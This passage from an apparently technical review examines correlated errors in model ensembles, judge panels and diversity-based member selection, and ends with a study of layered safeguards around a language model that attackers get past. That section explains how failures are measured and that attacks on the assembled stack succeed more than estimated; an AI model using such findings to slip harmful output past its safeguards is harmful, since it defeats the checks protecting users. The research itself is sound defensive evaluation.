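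For image classifiers that differ only in their random seed, the error correlations calculated earlier were 0.57 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. At those correlations, 21 copies would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the numbers are consistent with the view that changing developers adds more diversity than changing seeds.

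Kohli found that a panel of nine language-model judges had an effective number of about 2.2 votes, and that five of the judges were enough to reach 90 per cent of that. The panel beat its best single judge by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. The *SynthAVE* panel had a similar effective number but beat all of its members. A builder therefore can't use the effective number to decide between the panel's vote and its best member.

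The effective number of votes also doesn't determine how accurate an ensemble's vote is. The two three-member ensembles with an error correlation of 0.375 in the earlier table both have 1.7 effective votes, but one ensemble's vote is wrong three times as often as the other's. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes a related distinction for panels of judges between how dependent the members are on average and which decisions a single vote could change.

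*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models from eight families that answer questions about pictures. The correlation between models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Bugaud puts the effective number of independent voters at 2.86, using a formula based on squared correlations. Kohli's formula would give about 1.7 for the same models, so effective numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

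Five of Bugaud's 17 models came from one family, so when they shared an error they could outvote models with better answers. On 2.5 per cent of the questions in one test, the best model was right but the weighted vote was wrong. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on those questions from zero to 26 per cent. However, it also gave weak families more influence, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a group of easier questions that made up 48 per cent of the test, which roughly cancelled the gain.

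### When lower correlation changes little

Pairing models from different families can lower the correlation between their errors without making them fail together much less often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They used 15 models from five families, and trained simple classifiers on each model's internal signals to judge whether it accepted a claim.

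With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint acceptance rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint acceptance rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so family was a poor guide to which pair to choose.

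This follows from the joint-failure formula given earlier, which depends on the members' error rates as well as their correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing the second model with one that has the same error rate but a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent. If the replacement instead accepts 25 per cent of false claims, at the same correlation of 0.26, the figure is 9.5 per cent and most of the benefit is lost.

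### Choosing members for measured diversity

A builder can also measure how different the models are and choose members on that basis. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with a file compressor. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compared the responses by

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

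where C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together. If the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If they share less structure and compress to 850 bytes together, it is 0.9. The researchers then removed the part of this distance that the length of the responses and the frequency of each character could explain, which they estimated by shuffling the text.

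Pairs of models with a greater remaining distance shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, but the partial correlation was only −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when the compression measure was held fixed.

Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible five-model ensembles and compared the 200 most diverse with others of equal ability. An ensemble gave an answer if at least three members agreed on it, and otherwise abstained.

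| Per 100 questions | Chosen for diversity | Equal ability, not chosen for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The selection reduced wrong answers by about a tenth, and most of that reduction became extra correct answers. The gain is modest, but it required no new training or labelled examples from the tests. Member accuracy stayed the same, so the selection avoided the problem Abe and colleagues found when builders choose weaker networks because they disagree more.

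The benefit disappeared under a stricter rule that required four of the five members to agree. The diverse ensembles then abstained more often, but they gave no fewer wrong answers than the others when all answered the same number of questions. Making an ordinary ensemble abstain more would have reduced errors just as much.

### Measuring whether layered safeguards fail together

Companies often surround a language model with several safeguards, each of which is supposed to stop harmful requests or answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed treat a stack of seven safeguards as an ensemble in which any one member can block an attack. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

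- **The same behaviours are vulnerable.** An attacker can obtain the same kinds of harmful answer past each safeguard, using a different input for each.
- **The safeguards fail on the same input.** One input gets past both safeguards in a pair.
- **The assembled stack fails.** An attacker who targets all the safeguards together gets past them all.

Suppose an attacker tries to obtain ten kinds of harmful answer and succeeds with the same six against safeguard A and safeguard B. Measured by kind of answer, the safeguards' failures are perfectly correlated. But each safeguard might block all six inputs that got past the other, so no input tried so far would defeat both. An input designed to defeat both might still exist, and only an attack on the combined stack can test for it. The difference between failure on the same input and failure of the stack is similar to the difference between premises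 3 and 4.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how much correlation appears without any safeguards. They ran one attack three times against the unprotected model, with different seeds, and recorded which behaviours it obtained each time. The correlations between runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Some behaviours are easier to obtain than others, so any two records of success will look alike.

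When measured by behaviour, none of the 21 pairs of safeguards could be distinguished from that baseline. Five pairs were above it, but by at most 0.026, and the typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. One safeguard blocked almost everything, so its results hardly varied and its correlations were close to zero. Among the 15 pairs without it, adjusting for each behaviour's difficulty removed 71 per cent of the correlation.

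A correlation near 0.62 is far from independence. The result means the experiment could not separate weaknesses shared by two safeguards from the difficulty of the behaviours. The same problem affects the language-model studies above, where an error correlation of 0.36 partly reflects hard questions. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had a comparable baseline because they included networks that differed only in their starting weights.

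Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated the whole stack's failure rate by combining the results for individual safeguards, then attacked the assembled stack. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the stack failed more often than they had estimated.
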